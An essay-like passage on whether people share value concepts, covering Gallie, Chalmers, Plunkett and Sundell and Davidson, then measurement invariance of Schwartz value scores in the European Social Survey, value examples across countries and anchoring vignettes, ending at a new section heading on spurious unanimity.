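In a 1956 lecture, W. B. Gallie described words such as "art" and "democracy" as essentially contested concepts. People use them to praise a complex achievement, but can reasonably differ about which parts of it matter most. Gallie imagines a sport, similar to skittles, in which nobody keeps score. One team is known for speed and another for accuracy or spin, and the "champions" are whichever team plays the game best. Supporters of different teams disagree about which team that is, and no rule can settle who is right.

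According to Gallie, they still share a concept if two further conditions hold. They must all accept the authority of an original exemplar, such as an early team whose play every later team claims to carry on. Their rivalry must also plausibly help to maintain or improve on what the exemplar achieved. For democracy, the exemplar is a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality, and very different political movements claim to have inherited the French Revolution. Gallie needed these conditions to distinguish a contested concept from a confused one, where people use one word for several unrelated things.

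The missionary and the islanders don't meet the first condition. His model of a good person is presumably a saint and theirs a warrior, and neither side claims to be the true follower of the other's model. Gallie's account fits disputes within a tradition much better than disputes between people from separate traditions.

Even within a tradition, a shared exemplar may not be enough to establish a shared concept. Marta and Jonas might both take as their model of fairness a parent who cuts a cake into equal slices for equally hungry children. Marta admires the equal slices, while Jonas admires the match between slices and appetites and would give a hungrier child more. These different reasons lead them to different rotas. The example gives them somewhere to begin an argument, but it leaves open whether they have one concept of fairness or two that coincide in this case.

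Gallie also requires the parties to know that others contest their use of the word. Political theorists arguing about democracy know this, but someone who ticks "fairness" on a questionnaire may never have thought about it.

### Banning the word

In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers offers a practical test that starts from a story by William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them, and people disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if the phrase means passing in front of it, then to one side, then behind. Once people distinguish the two senses, they have nothing left to argue about.

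Chalmers calls a dispute verbal, in a broad sense, when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some word means. His test is to ban the word and ask the parties to state what they still disagree about. If they can name something, and it was part of the original dispute, then the dispute was at least partly about the world. If they can't, it was probably verbal. When the parties define the word differently, Chalmers suggests replacing it with numbered versions, one for each definition.

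Let "fair₁" mean that both flatmates do the same hours and "fair₂" mean that their hours are in proportion to the nights they spend in the flat. Marta and Jonas agree that the equal rota is fair₁ and not fair₂, and that the proportional rota is fair₂ and not fair₁. But they still disagree about whether their rota ought to be fair₁ or fair₂. That is a disagreement about what to do, so their dispute was only partly verbal.

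The test also works on agreements. Chalmers notes that two people may accept the same sentence only because they understand a word in it differently. Marta and Jonas might agree in this way that "fairness matters more than thrift", and the two citizens who disagree about guns might agree in this way that "security comes first". Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right response to a merely verbal dispute seems to be to declare it over. By the same reasoning, people who find that an agreement is merely verbal should stop relying on it.

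The missionary case is a problem for the test. If "good" is banned, the two sides will argue about whom people ought to admire. If "ought", "admire" and every other word of that kind are banned too, they can only list facts that nobody disputes, such as how many scalps a man has. By the usual rule, their dispute would then be verbal. Chalmers thinks this would be the wrong verdict, because the two sides still disagree but have no words left to express it. Some concepts are so basic that no simpler terms can express what is at issue in a dispute about them. He calls these bedrock concepts and suggests that a moral "ought" may be one.

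But a bedrock dispute and a verbal one look the same here, since in both cases the parties have nothing more to say once they stop using the disputed word. Chalmers admits he has no foolproof way of telling them apart. Some moral subjectivists would say that the missionary and the islanders are each reporting their own preferences, so their dispute is verbal. To reject that view, we already need to believe that "ought" expresses something the two sides share, which is what we hoped to learn from the test.

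The difficulty affects "good" and "ought" much more than labels on a typical list of values, such as "fairness" or "security", because people can usually describe in other words what they take those values to require. The test is useful for such labels, even though it often ends in a disagreement about what people ought to do.

### Arguing about what a word should mean

Hare reasoned that because the missionary and the islanders disagree, they must mean the same thing by "good". Plunkett and Sundell reject this inference because people who mean different things by a word can still disagree about how to use it.

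One of Plunkett and Sundell's examples is an argument about whether Secretariat, a champion racehorse, was an athlete. Two sports fans may know everything relevant about the horse, but one uses "athlete" only for humans and the other doesn't, so each says something true in their own sense. The fans can still really disagree if, say, they are listing the century's greatest athletes and must decide whether a horse can be included. Plunkett and Sundell call this kind of exchange a metalinguistic negotiation. Speakers use a word in a certain way to get others to use it that way, usually without explicitly discussing the word itself.

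Such arguments can matter a great deal. Chalmers discusses similar cases, such as "torture" and "terrorism", where a community's decision about what the word covers may change how people treat an act. In his terms, these disputes may be verbal without being *merely* verbal. The astronomers who argued about whether Pluto was a planet agreed about Pluto itself, but they had to decide which use of "planet" would best serve science and the public.

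On this account, the missionary wants the islanders to stop using their highest term of praise for killers, and he can want that whether or not he and they mean the same thing by "good". Similarly, the Earthling and the Twin Earthling can argue about which property should guide praise and blame even if, as the naturalist says, their words refer to different properties.

Plunkett and Sundell's explanation still depends on the word having a similar role in both communities. The sports fans care about "athlete" because athletes get onto the list, and the missionary cares about "good" because the islanders honour and imitate the people they call good. If "good" on the island were only a name for men over six feet tall, he would have no reason to argue over it. This role is close to what Hare called the word's commending use, but unlike Hare, Plunkett and Sundell deny that the disagreement proves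 that this role is the word's meaning.

A weakness of the account is that most people who argue about goodness would deny that they are arguing about a word. Marta thinks she is telling Jonas what fairness is. People often misdescribe their own arguments, so this isn't decisive, but an outsider still needs evidence before treating a moral dispute as a negotiation over a word. It would help to know whether Marta loses interest once Jonas lets her have the word and keeps his proportional rota under another name. She probably wouldn't, which would mean that she wanted something else more than the word.

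### What an interpreter has to share

Hare stipulates that the missionary's grammar book is correct. Donald Davidson, in his work on interpretation, asks how anyone could write such a book. He applies his answer to values in several essays in *Problems of Rationality* (Davidson, 2004), including a slightly altered version of "Judging Interpersonal Interests" (1986).

The interpreter begins without a dictionary and has to work out what people mean, what they believe and what they want, all from the same behaviour. Davidson has an example about two mountains. A climber wants to see into the next valley. The first mountain is easier but may not have the view, while the second is harder and certainly has it. Let an easy climb with the view be worth 1 to her, an easy climb without it 0, and the hard climb *v*. If she thinks the chance of a view from the first mountain is *p*, then that climb is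 worth

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

to her on average, and she will choose it if *p* is greater than *v*. Someone who sees her set off up the easy mountain learns only that *p* > *v*. She may be confident of the view, or she may just hate hard climbs. If she explains herself in an unknown language, the meaning of her words is a third unknown.

More observations help, but only if the interpreter makes some assumptions. If people accept a sentence whenever it rains and reject it when the rain stops, the natural guess is that the sentence means "it's raining". That guess assumes that they notice the rain and are mostly right about it. The interpreter must also assume that they are fairly consistent, since someone who accepted every sentence along with its opposite would give no clue to what any of them meant. Davidson calls this policy rational accommodation, or charity, and argues that interpreters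 have no alternative to it.

An interpreter must also make assumptions about what people want, because if they might want anything, any behaviour would fit any translation. So the interpreter has to presume that similar things cause similar evaluations in other people, though further evidence can often override this in a particular case. A successful interpretation will therefore find many beliefs and values that the two sides share. Davidson concludes that common ground is "not subsequent to understanding, but a condition of it". If someone seemed to share none of our values, we would have no reason to think we had understood them, or even that they had thoughts to understand.

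Whoever wrote the grammar book could not have learned that the islanders' word meant "good" by watching them praise men with scalps, because that evidence would equally suit a word for "fierce" or "rich". The author must have heard them use the word for other things the author also thought good, such as fresh food, sound boats and a child's recovery from a fever. Only this agreement about ordinary things would have made it reasonable to conclude that the islanders were commending the scalp collectors too.

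Davidson also mentions a real missionary, Thomas Bridges, who worked in Patagonia in the 1880s. Darwin had taken the people there for simple brutes whose language was a series of grunts, but Bridges found a complex language with a large vocabulary. Davidson takes the story from the travel writer Bruce Chatwin, who remarks that Europeans often found few words for moral ideas in such languages and assumed that the ideas were missing too. They had failed to interpret the languages and wrongly concluded that the speakers lacked values.

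In the 1986 essay, Davidson considers a woman who is selling a house that two people want to buy. If she is to decide by finding out how much each of them wants it and then comparing the strengths of their desires, she needs a basis for the comparison. Davidson rejects proposals to put everyone's desires on one scale by giving every person's best outcome one score and every person's worst outcome another. That may be a fair way to treat people, but it is a decision about fairness and doesn't show whose desire is stronger. Behaviour isn't enough to show this either, because if we multiply all of one buyer's scores by ten, the new scores predict the same choices.

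Davidson answers that the seller's values already provide the basis for comparison. The seller had to use them to find out what the buyers wanted, so she has related both buyers' desires to her own before she compares them.

One worry is that the seller is using her own values as the standard for measuring other people's. Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, describes Davidson's interpreters as projecting parts of their own mental states onto others. Davidson accepts that they do this but denies that it distorts anything. To call it a distortion, we would need an idea of what people's desires are "really" like apart from what the best interpretation finds, and he thinks we have none.

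This reply works better against the charge that all interpretation is biased than against the charge that one interpreter is. Suppose two interpreters, one who shares Marta's idea of fairness and one who shares Jonas's, study a family whose older children get more food. The first may conclude that the parents care little about fairness, and the second that they care about it a great deal. Davidson allows that more than one interpretation can sometimes be correct, but if these two are equally good, how highly the parents rank fairness depends on who is interpreting them. To agree, the interpreters would have to look at the rest of the family's life and perhaps give up their own first idea of fairness.

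The argument is also less convincing about how strongly people desire things than about what they desire. The seller may need to assume that both buyers value shelter and quiet as she does, but it is hard to see how she could infer from this that one buyer's desire for the house is exactly twice the other's. Davidson concedes that changing the unit used to measure someone's desires does not affect the explanation of their behaviour. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* considers a solution based on Davidson, then looks for alternatives. Williams (2023), in *Affect, desire and interpretation*, keeps the general approach but requires an interpretation to also fit how pleasant or unpleasant people's experiences feel. On this account, the added evidence is what makes it possible to compare their desires. The need for such a large addition suggests that shared values alone do not supply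 a common unit.

Davidson doesn't require people to share any particular value. The limits on how far their values can differ are vague and depend on the whole pattern, so we can understand a big difference in one place if there is enough agreement elsewhere. He expects disagreement about particular acts to be easier to understand than disagreement about general principles. On his view, Marta and Jonas can still mean different things by fairness, and the islanders can still admire men whom the missionary abhors.

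In places, however, he makes the stronger claim that if a difference in values is not due to ignorance or confusion, it isn't genuine and the interpretation must be bad. That would rule out Moral Twin Earth, where both peoples may know all the facts and reason perfectly well. But the need for common ground doesn't support this claim. An interpreter who has found many shared judgements can understand one that isn't shared, even if no further fact would bring the two sides to agree on it.

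Chalmers argues that charity is a poor guide to bedrock concepts, because two communities can share a basic concept and apply it very differently. A charitable interpreter who hears the islanders praise killers may decide too soon that their word doesn't mean "good". Davidson allows that conclusion when people "deviate wildly" from our usage. Since he also asks interpreters to consider everything else the islanders say and do, the two views may differ little in practice, but neither philosopher says how much deviation would show that the word means something else.

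### Comparing two rankings

Marta and Jonas both rank fairness above thrift. On Hare's account, they commend both values, but fairness more strongly. Because people use every label on the list to commend, only descriptive meaning can distinguish one label from another, and the flatmates' descriptive meanings differ. Hare can therefore treat their argument about the rota as real, but this doesn't make their rankings comparable.

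On Gallie's view, the match could be informative if both people see their idea of fairness as the best continuation of the same tradition. A researcher could then count how many people put that disputed ideal first. The count would measure loyalty to the ideal but would give little information about which rota people want. It would also have to exclude anyone who traces the word to a different exemplar.

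A researcher who followed Chalmers would ask both flatmates to rank fair₁, fair₂ and thrift instead of comparing these rankings, much as the city could split "security" into two labels. She could do this for any label that people can explain in other words.

On Plunkett and Sundell's account, agreement about which value comes first may be a sign of conflict to come. Both flatmates have agreed that fairness comes first, so whoever decides what counts as fair will probably get to choose the rota. The more highly everyone ranks a label, the more reason they have to fight over its meaning. The comparison that matters is therefore between the meanings that people want the group to adopt.

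If Davidson is right, any two people who understand each other share enough values for some comparison to be possible, though these may not be the values on a given list. The guarantee is even weaker when a third person does the comparing. Davidson doesn't count values, but suppose that a researcher agrees with Marta on 80 of 100 value judgements and with Jonas on 80. Marta and Jonas must then agree with each other on at least 60. Those 60 might all concern things like pain, hunger and the care of children, and none might concern housework. To find out, the researcher would have to ask about particular cases, as whoever wrote the grammar book did, because a ranking of bare words doesn't include any.

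## Comparing the value scores of different countries

The European Social Survey has questioned people in about 30 countries every two years since 2002. It measures values with questions from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which don't ask anyone to rank words such as "security" or "tradition". His theory distinguishes ten basic values by the goal behind each: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Universalism is concern for all people and for nature, while benevolence is concern for the people close to you. Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, where neighbours such as power and achievement go well together and values far apart, such as achievement and benevolence, tend to conflict.

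In its first 11 rounds, the survey used 21 short portraits of people, three for universalism and two for each of the other values. One self-direction portrait describes someone who likes having new ideas and doing things in an original way. Respondents say how much each person is like them, choosing one of six answers from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". A respondent's score for a value is the average of their answers to its portraits, and a country's score is the average of its respondents' scores.

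A researcher can use these scores to report that Spaniards value security more than Danes do, but the comparison is fair only if the portraits measure security the same way in both countries. Statisticians call this condition measurement invariance and can test part of it.

### Intercepts, loadings and levels of invariance

Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, set out the standard model. The answer that person *i* in country *j* gives to a question is

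*y*ᵢⱼ = *ν*ⱼ + *λ*ⱼ*η*ᵢⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

Here *η* is how strongly the person holds the value, which nobody can observe directly. The intercept *ν* is the expected answer from someone whose *η* is zero. The loading *λ* is how much the answer rises when *η* rises by one unit, and *ε* is an error that averages to zero.

Take two invented countries, Northland and Southland, whose people hold security equally strongly, with an average *η* of 4. A question about security has a loading of 0.8 in both countries, but its intercept is 1.0 in Northland and 1.5 in Southland. The average answers are then

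- Northland: 1.0 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2
- Southland: 1.5 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.7

Suppose Southlanders score half a point higher on security than people in another country, even though they don't care more about it. The translator may have made the person described in the survey sound less timid, or Southlanders may be more willing to agree with an interviewer.

Unequal loadings distort a different comparison, that of how much old and young people differ in each country. Suppose that in both countries *η* is one unit higher among the old than among the young. With a loading of 0.8, their answers differ by 0.8. If the loading in Southland were 0.4, their answers would differ by 0.4 there, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that age matters half as much in Southland.

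The three main levels of invariance build on one another:

| Level | What must be the same in every country | What researchers may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions measure which value | Nothing yet |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Relationships, such as how much a value rises with age |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | The countries' averages |

To test for these levels, researchers first fit the model with loadings and intercepts that can differ between countries, then refit it with equal loadings, and then with equal intercepts too. If the fit gets much worse at some step, that level fails. Researchers often measure fit with the comparative fit index, on which 1 is a perfect fit, and commonly treat a drop of more than about 0.01 as a failure.

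Researchers need several questions about a value to tell a higher intercept from a stronger value, since either would raise the average answer to a single question. Suppose the three universalism questions all have a loading of 0.8 in both countries, and their average answers are 4.2, 4.2 and 4.2 in Northland but 4.2, 4.2 and 4.7 in Southland. If Southlanders held universalism more strongly, all three averages should be higher. Only the third is, so that question's intercept probably differs. Researchers can then let that intercept vary and compare the countries using the other two questions. This compromise, called partial invariance, requires at least two questions per value with equal loadings and intercepts across countries.

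If all three Southland averages were 4.7, however, the gap would appear in the model as a stronger value, and the test would not detect a problem, even if the real reason was that Southlanders tend to pick high answers. Subtracting each person's average answer to all 21 portraits would correct for a general habit of that kind, but not for one that affects only universalism, such as trying to sound tolerant out of politeness.

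The test also misses many differences in interpretation. Wade and Irene, the two citizens who disagree about guns, would probably both choose "very much like me" for a person who wants to be safe. The model uses only their answers to the survey questions, and none of the questions is about what makes people safe. If half of every country thought like Wade and half like Irene, the loadings and intercepts could be equal everywhere, and security would then pass at all three levels.

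Schwartz might reply that this is as it should be. In his theory, a value is a goal that applies across situations, and a survey can correctly show that Wade and Irene care equally about staying safe. But that result would not help a city decide its gun policy.

### Results from the European Social Survey

Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing values back in*, tested the portraits on the survey's first round, with 39,596 respondents in 20 countries. They could not separate all ten values because the answers for some pairs were too closely related. In single countries, the model could distinguish only five to eight values. For the joint analysis, they merged power with achievement, conformity with tradition, and universalism with benevolence, which left seven. This meant they could not rank the countries on tradition alone, although they suggest that a longer questionnaire would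 have kept the ten values separate.

After some adjustments to the model, configural and metric invariance both held for the seven values, each with a comparative fit index of 0.91. When Davidov and colleagues also forced the intercepts to be equal across countries, the index fell to 0.82, so scalar invariance failed. They concluded that the values probably have the same meaning in all 20 countries, but that researchers should not compare the average importance of all seven across all 20 at once.

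"Probably" is needed because equal loadings are, in their words, only a "necessary" condition for equal meaning. They also found that the relations among the seven values vary from country to country, so two values that conflict strongly in one country may conflict only weakly in another.

Averages were easier to compare across smaller groups of countries. For Denmark and Spain, they became comparable on all seven values once Davidov and colleagues let five intercepts differ between the two countries. Spaniards gave more importance to security, by 0.91 of a point, and to power and achievement, by 0.42. Danes gave more to hedonism, by 0.40. The two countries did not differ on stimulation.

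Denmark and Belgium were also comparable on all seven values, but Belgium and Spain were comparable on only five, which did not include stimulation and hedonism. So we can compare Danes' hedonism scores with those of Spaniards or Belgians, but we can't compare Belgians' scores with Spaniards'. This is probably because the test tolerates small differences, and two small differences can add up to one that is too large. This makes it difficult to rank countries, because a ranking needs every country to be comparable with every other.

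Scalar invariance is even harder to reach when the comparison also covers several years. In *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) tested the three universalism questions in 15 countries over six survey rounds, from 2002 to 2012. They treated each country in each round as a separate group, for a total of 90 groups and 173,071 respondents. Metric invariance held for all 90 groups, but even partial scalar invariance held for only 37. None of the 37 were from Switzerland or Denmark, because two of the three questions, on listening to people who are different and on caring for nature, had deviant intercepts there.

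Zercher and colleagues then tried a more lenient test, which requires loadings and intercepts to be only approximately equal. It treats the differences between groups as draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a small variance, which they set at 0.05. On this test, they could compare 73 of the 90 groups. The corrected averages sometimes followed different trends from the raw ones. In Poland, the raw scores for universalism rose considerably between 2002 and 2012, but the corrected scores didn't rise at all. In Ireland, the raw scores were flat and the corrected ones rose slightly.

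It is debatable how much the 73 should reassure us. The permitted differences have a variance of 0.05, or a standard deviation of about 0.22, so 95% of them lie within 0.44 of zero. If the intercepts are in the units of the six-point scale, 0.44 is nearly as large as the half-point difference between Northland and Southland. Leitgöb and colleagues explain that the method works well when many small differences cancel out, and recommend caution when the differences are large or systematic. The final model also only just passed, scoring 0.052 on its main measure of fit, where a value around 0.50 would indicate a good fit.

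*Measurement invariance of human values across time and countries* is the most extensive analysis so far, covering 374,565 people in 261 national samples from all 11 rounds that used the old portraits, from 2002 to 2024. If we ignore the year in which people answered, both the relationships among values and the pattern of averages are comparable across countries. But if we treat each country in each round as a separate group, there is evidence that the results may not be comparable.

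The results for comparisons over time are worse. Only 17 of the 35 countries that took part more than once showed metric invariance from round to round, so in the other 18 the portraits did not relate to the values in a stable way. Earlier tests of the first three rounds were more encouraging and found scalar invariance over time within countries, according to Zercher and colleagues. The newer analysis also finds that the model's fit has worsened over the years and that the basic structure of the values has changed. For about half the countries, it is therefore hard to tell whether people's values have changed since 2002 or whether the questions now measure something else.

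The same difficulty can appear within one country. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* tested a longer Schwartz questionnaire in China, after combining the values into four broad groups. Scalar invariance held between men and women, but only metric invariance held between age groups, so researchers can't safely compare the average scores of young and old Chinese people.

The survey has since replaced the portraits, starting with its twelfth round in 2025 and 2026. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes the new version, which has 20 portraits, most of them one sentence long, with the same wording for men and women. The new scores are not directly comparable with the old ones, and nobody had tested the new version for invariance when the paper was written because the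 data had not yet come in.

The designers did, however, interview people about what the new portraits meant to them. In 2024, interviewers went through the questions in Arabic, German and Russian with 21 people living in Germany, some of them refugees. Most understood the portraits as intended. But one portrait for security describes a person who wants a strong state that can defend its citizens, and it drew the comment that "it is not clear which state is meant". Some Ukrainian refugees also asked whether to answer as they were before the war or as they were now. The designers added the word "now" to the instructions and explained in a note to translators that "the state" means the state of the country where the respondent lives.

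Twenty-one interviews are too few to show how common such problems are, but they can show what the problem is, which a statistical test can't. If the question about the state had a deviant intercept in a sample of refugees, researchers would know that something was wrong, but they would still have to guess that people had two states in mind.

### Does failed invariance matter?

Most researchers who compare countries' values ignore these problems, and some political scientists think they are right to. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) argue in *Non-Invariance* that the problem of failed invariance is overstated. They are mainly interested in emancipative values, meaning support for freedom of choice and equality of opportunity, which differ greatly between countries.

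Welzel and colleagues trace much of the failure to scales having a highest and a lowest answer. When a country's average is close to either end, its people's answers can't vary much. On a scale from 1 to 6, answers with an average of *m* have a variance of at most (6 − *m*)(*m* − 1). This limit is 6.25 for an average of 3.5, but only 0.96 for an average of 5.8. Answers that hardly vary can't rise and fall together by much, so the loadings differ between a country with an average near the end of the scale and one with an average near the middle, even if everyone understands the questions in the same way. A failed test therefore doesn't prove that people in different cultures mean different things.

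They also think the test checks for the wrong thing. The standard, reflective model treats the answers as effects of one underlying value, so they should go up and down together. A formative model defines the value as a combination of its parts. For example, a measure of social status might add up income and education, and a low income could offset a good education without making the measure invalid. If emancipative values are like that, their parts need not be related in the same way in every country. In *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), Welzel had already complained that researchers who insist on "internal coherence" throw out measures with strong "external linkages", meaning measures that are related to other things, such as the quality of a country's democracy, in the way that theory predicts.

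Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reject each of these arguments. They think Welzel and colleagues give too little theoretical reason for treating values as formative and don't discuss the drawbacks of doing so. They answer the argument about the arithmetic of scales by pointing to models designed for ordered answers, which treat each answer as a step on a continuous scale with no upper or lower end. These models can detect a strong relation between questions even if most people pick the top answer. They also argue that it is circular to use external linkages to show that a measure is comparable, because a correlation across countries is meaningful only if the countries' scores are already comparable.

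The reply about ordered answers is less helpful for some of the older results, because Davidov and colleagues' 2008 test treated the six answers as points on a continuous scale, a choice they defended with simulation studies. But Welzel and colleagues' explanation depends on large differences between countries' averages, and for Schwartz's values these differences are fairly small. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) cites research in which a person's country explained on average only 2–12% of the variation in how important people found these values. So the ends of the scale better explain failures in worldwide comparisons of emancipative values than failures among 20 European countries.

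Countries' value scores can also correlate strongly with external measures when the scores of particular countries are seriously wrong. For example, if five countries have true scores of 3.0, 3.4, 3.8, 4.2 and 4.6 for some value, and scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a measure of democracy, the correlation is perfect. If a deviant intercept then raises the third country's value score by half a point, to 4.3, that country overtakes the fourth, but the correlation is still 0.94, which most researchers would take as excellent support for the measure. *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias* (Fischer, Karl and colleagues, 2023), a second critique, makes the same point.

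Welzel and colleagues answered both critiques in *Against the Mainstream*, arguing that non-invariance is an artefact of differing averages on scales with fixed ends. They seem right that a failed test doesn't show that people understand a value differently. But the failure still matters to someone who wants to rank countries. Southland's extra half point puts it above Northland whether the half point comes from a different idea of security, a clumsy translation or a habit of agreeing. When they call non-invariance "inconsequential", they are referring to how a measure relates to other variables, and a measure can relate to those variables as expected and still put countries in the wrong order.

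Neither side's statistics show what people have in mind when they answer. *Context Matters* hypothesizes that people in different countries interpret global solidarity differently because of their economic, cultural and political circumstances. It looks for evidence in the European Values Study, a survey that computer scientists have also used as input to aggregation. Asking people for examples is a more direct way to find out what they mean.

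### Asking people for examples

Psychologists call a concrete example of a value an instantiation, as a fork is an instantiation of cutlery. Hanel and colleagues wanted to know whether people in different countries associate the same value with different behaviour. They report earlier findings that gave reason to expect this. Turkish people valued equality as much as other Europeans did but supported gender equality less. In Turkey, people who cared more about equality in general were slightly less likely to support gender equality, while in most other European countries they were more likely to.

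For their first study, Hanel and colleagues recruited 630 people, mostly students: 189 in João Pessoa, Brazil; 214 in Dharwad, India; and 227 in Cardiff, United Kingdom. They chose the 23 values from Schwartz's list whose examples they expected to vary most. Each participant got four of these values and described typical situations in which each one mattered, including who was there and what they did. Each value received 23 to 44 sets of answers in each country.

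Participants within each country agreed little on examples of the values. Hanel and colleagues counted the examples that at least half of a country's participants had mentioned for a value. Across all 23 values, there were seven in Brazil, seven in the United Kingdom and none in India. For most values, no example was that common in any country. In both Brazil and the United Kingdom, at least half of the participants linked pleasure to time with friends and to time with family.

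Because people within a country varied so much, few differences between countries stood out. Only two examples differed by 50 percentage points or more. Putting rubbish in a bin was mentioned as a way of protecting the environment by 62% of Brazilians and 3% of Indians, and art was mentioned as an example of creativity by 57% of Britons and 6% of Indians. Smaller differences often had an obvious local reason. Indians mentioned caste when writing about equality, and some Brazilians mentioned electric fences when writing about family security. A few differences were more fundamental, as Brazilians tended to describe wealth in terms of a good family life, and social power as social responsibility.

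The Indian results may be less reliable because participants answered in English, which for most was not their first language, and Hanel and colleagues struggled to understand some of their answers. They left India out of the second study.

People may recognize an example they wouldn't have thought of themselves. Someone asked to name birds will rarely say "ostrich", but knows that an ostrich is one. The second study therefore gave 138 examples, six for each value, to 427 students in Brazil and 250 in the United Kingdom and asked which value each example promoted most. Most of the examples came from the first study, and Hanel and colleagues added some of their own. For each example, participants chose from six values or answered "don't know". Hanel and colleagues counted an example as correctly matched if significantly more people chose its original value than any other answer.

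Brazilians correctly matched 94 of the 138 examples they saw, and Britons 110 of 137. Both groups correctly matched 86 of 137 examples, or 63%. Recycling was easy to match, with 54 of 67 Brazilians and 42 of 43 Britons linking it to protecting the environment. Britons did about as well as Brazilians on examples that had come mainly from Brazil. Britons correctly matched 37 of 56, and Brazilians 37 of 57.

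For five examples, the two countries gave very different answers:

| Example | Most common view in Brazil | British view |
|---|---|---|
| Travelling | Pleasure (84%) | Freedom (75%) |
| A good work-life balance | Success (73%) | A varied life (79%) |
| Living your own life and not following the crowd | Self-discipline (84%) | Freedom (83%) |
| Customer service | Social justice (61%) | Helpfulness (83%) |
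| Being able to buy organic food | Not wealth (only 6% chose it) | Wealth (61%) |

The example about not following the crowd is the most surprising, because freedom and self-discipline are far apart on Schwartz's circle. If many Brazilians see independence as a form of self-discipline, a Brazilian and a Briton could rank freedom and self-discipline in opposite orders while admiring the same way of life.

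Hanel and colleagues conclude that people in different countries largely share the abstract meaning of values but differ in which examples come to mind. For Brazil and the United Kingdom the evidence supports this fairly well, at least among students, though it may overstate the agreement. Participants chose from a short list of values, and random alternatives made this easier, since recycling has little to do with most other values. They also only had to match an action to a value. Marta and Jonas would both say that a cleaning rota is a matter of fairness but still disagree about which rota is fair. Most of the examples had been freely offered as good illustrations of the value, so the study contained few actions that people consider good under one interpretation and bad under another.

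Variation within countries may matter more than the results for any particular value. Hanel's doctoral thesis, *Human values and value instantiations*, reports that groups such as people with more and less education are on average more than 90% similar in the abstract values they hold. It also repeats the finding that examples of values vary more within countries than between them. If two neighbours in Cardiff differ as much in their idea of protecting the environment as a Briton and a Brazilian do, then comparing countries is no riskier than comparing neighbours. But the problem then also exists within a single city, even if everyone there speaks the same language and answers the same questionnaire.

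### Anchoring vignettes

In 2004, Gary King, Christopher Murray and colleagues proposed another way to make answers comparable in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. Respondents use the same scale to rate themselves and a few invented people, who are described in passages called anchoring vignettes. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so differences in how respondents rate the invented people should reveal how each respondent uses the scale.

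Their best-known example comes from surveys in China and Mexico that asked people how much say they had in getting the government to deal with issues that interested them. The answers ranged from "no say" to "unlimited say". The Chinese reported having more say than the Mexicans did, which was hard to believe because Mexican voters had recently removed a party that had governed for about seventy years, and China had no competitive national elections.

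Respondents also read vignettes about five people who lacked clean drinking water and rated how much say each had in government. At one extreme, a woman and her neighbours were supporting an opposition candidate who had promised to fix the problem and looked likely to win. At the other, a man could not vote, thought nobody in government cared, and suffered in silence. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below this man's. When King and colleagues adjusted each person's self-rating for how that person had rated the vignettes, the order of the two countries reversed, with Mexicans having more political influence.

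The simplest version of the correction needs no statistical model. Suppose a Chinese and a Mexican respondent both say they have "little say". The Chinese respondent rates the silent man as having "some say", and the Mexican rates him as having "no say". The Chinese respondent is therefore below the silent man and the Mexican above him, although they gave the same answer about themselves. One vignette allows three positions, because a respondent can be below, level with or above the person described. Five vignettes allow eleven if the respondent rates them in the expected order with no ties.

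The method assumes response consistency, which means that people use the scale in the same way for themselves as for the people in the vignettes. It also assumes vignette equivalence, which means that, apart from random error, everyone understands each vignette as describing the same amount of the same thing.

Vignettes could correct the kind of error that separated Northland's value scores from Southland's. Suppose a vignette describes a woman who turns down a better-paid job because it would mean moving to a dangerous area, and respondents rate how important security is to her. If Southlanders pick answers half a point higher for everyone, they might rate her at 4.1 where Northlanders rate her at 3.6. Southlanders rate themselves at 4.7 and Northlanders at 4.2, so both groups are 0.6 above her, and comparing these gaps removes the false difference. Schwartz's portraits already describe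 invented people, but respondents only say how similar they are to each person. To use the portraits as vignettes, researchers would also have to ask how important the value is to that person.

Response consistency is doubtful for values, because many people want to look good and may judge their own honesty or tolerance more generously than a stranger's. The correction would then be wrong by the amount that people flatter themselves. If Southlanders and Northlanders flattered themselves equally, the comparison between the countries might still be valid.

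Vignette equivalence is a bigger obstacle, because it requires people to agree on what a value means when judging the vignettes, and people who interpret the value differently don't. Suppose one vignette describes Ana, who insists that everyone in her flat do the same number of hours of housework, and another describes Ben, who insists that people who are often away do less. One respondent, Marta, would say that fairness matters a great deal to Ana and little to Ben, while another, Jonas, would say the opposite. If Marta and Jonas both rated their own commitment to fairness at 5 out of 6, neither Ana nor Ben could serve as a common reference point for comparing their ratings.

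A researcher would at least notice that Marta and Jonas had ranked the vignettes in opposite orders, which a difference in how they used the scale could not explain. When people disagree about what a value means, vignettes may therefore be more useful for finding out what each person means by it than for correcting their scores.

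## A bridge that everyone wants for opposite reasons

If people mean different things by the same values, a city could compare what they want done instead of comparing their values. When everyone ranks two actions the same way, they seem to have nothing left to argue about.

According to the Pareto principle in economics, if everyone in a society prefers one option to another, the society should prefer it too. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, rejects this principle, arguing that unanimous preferences carry no weight when people have conflicting reasons for them. *Philippe Mongin*, an obituary, credits him with coining "spurious unanimity" for such cases and gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

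### Three claims about reasons

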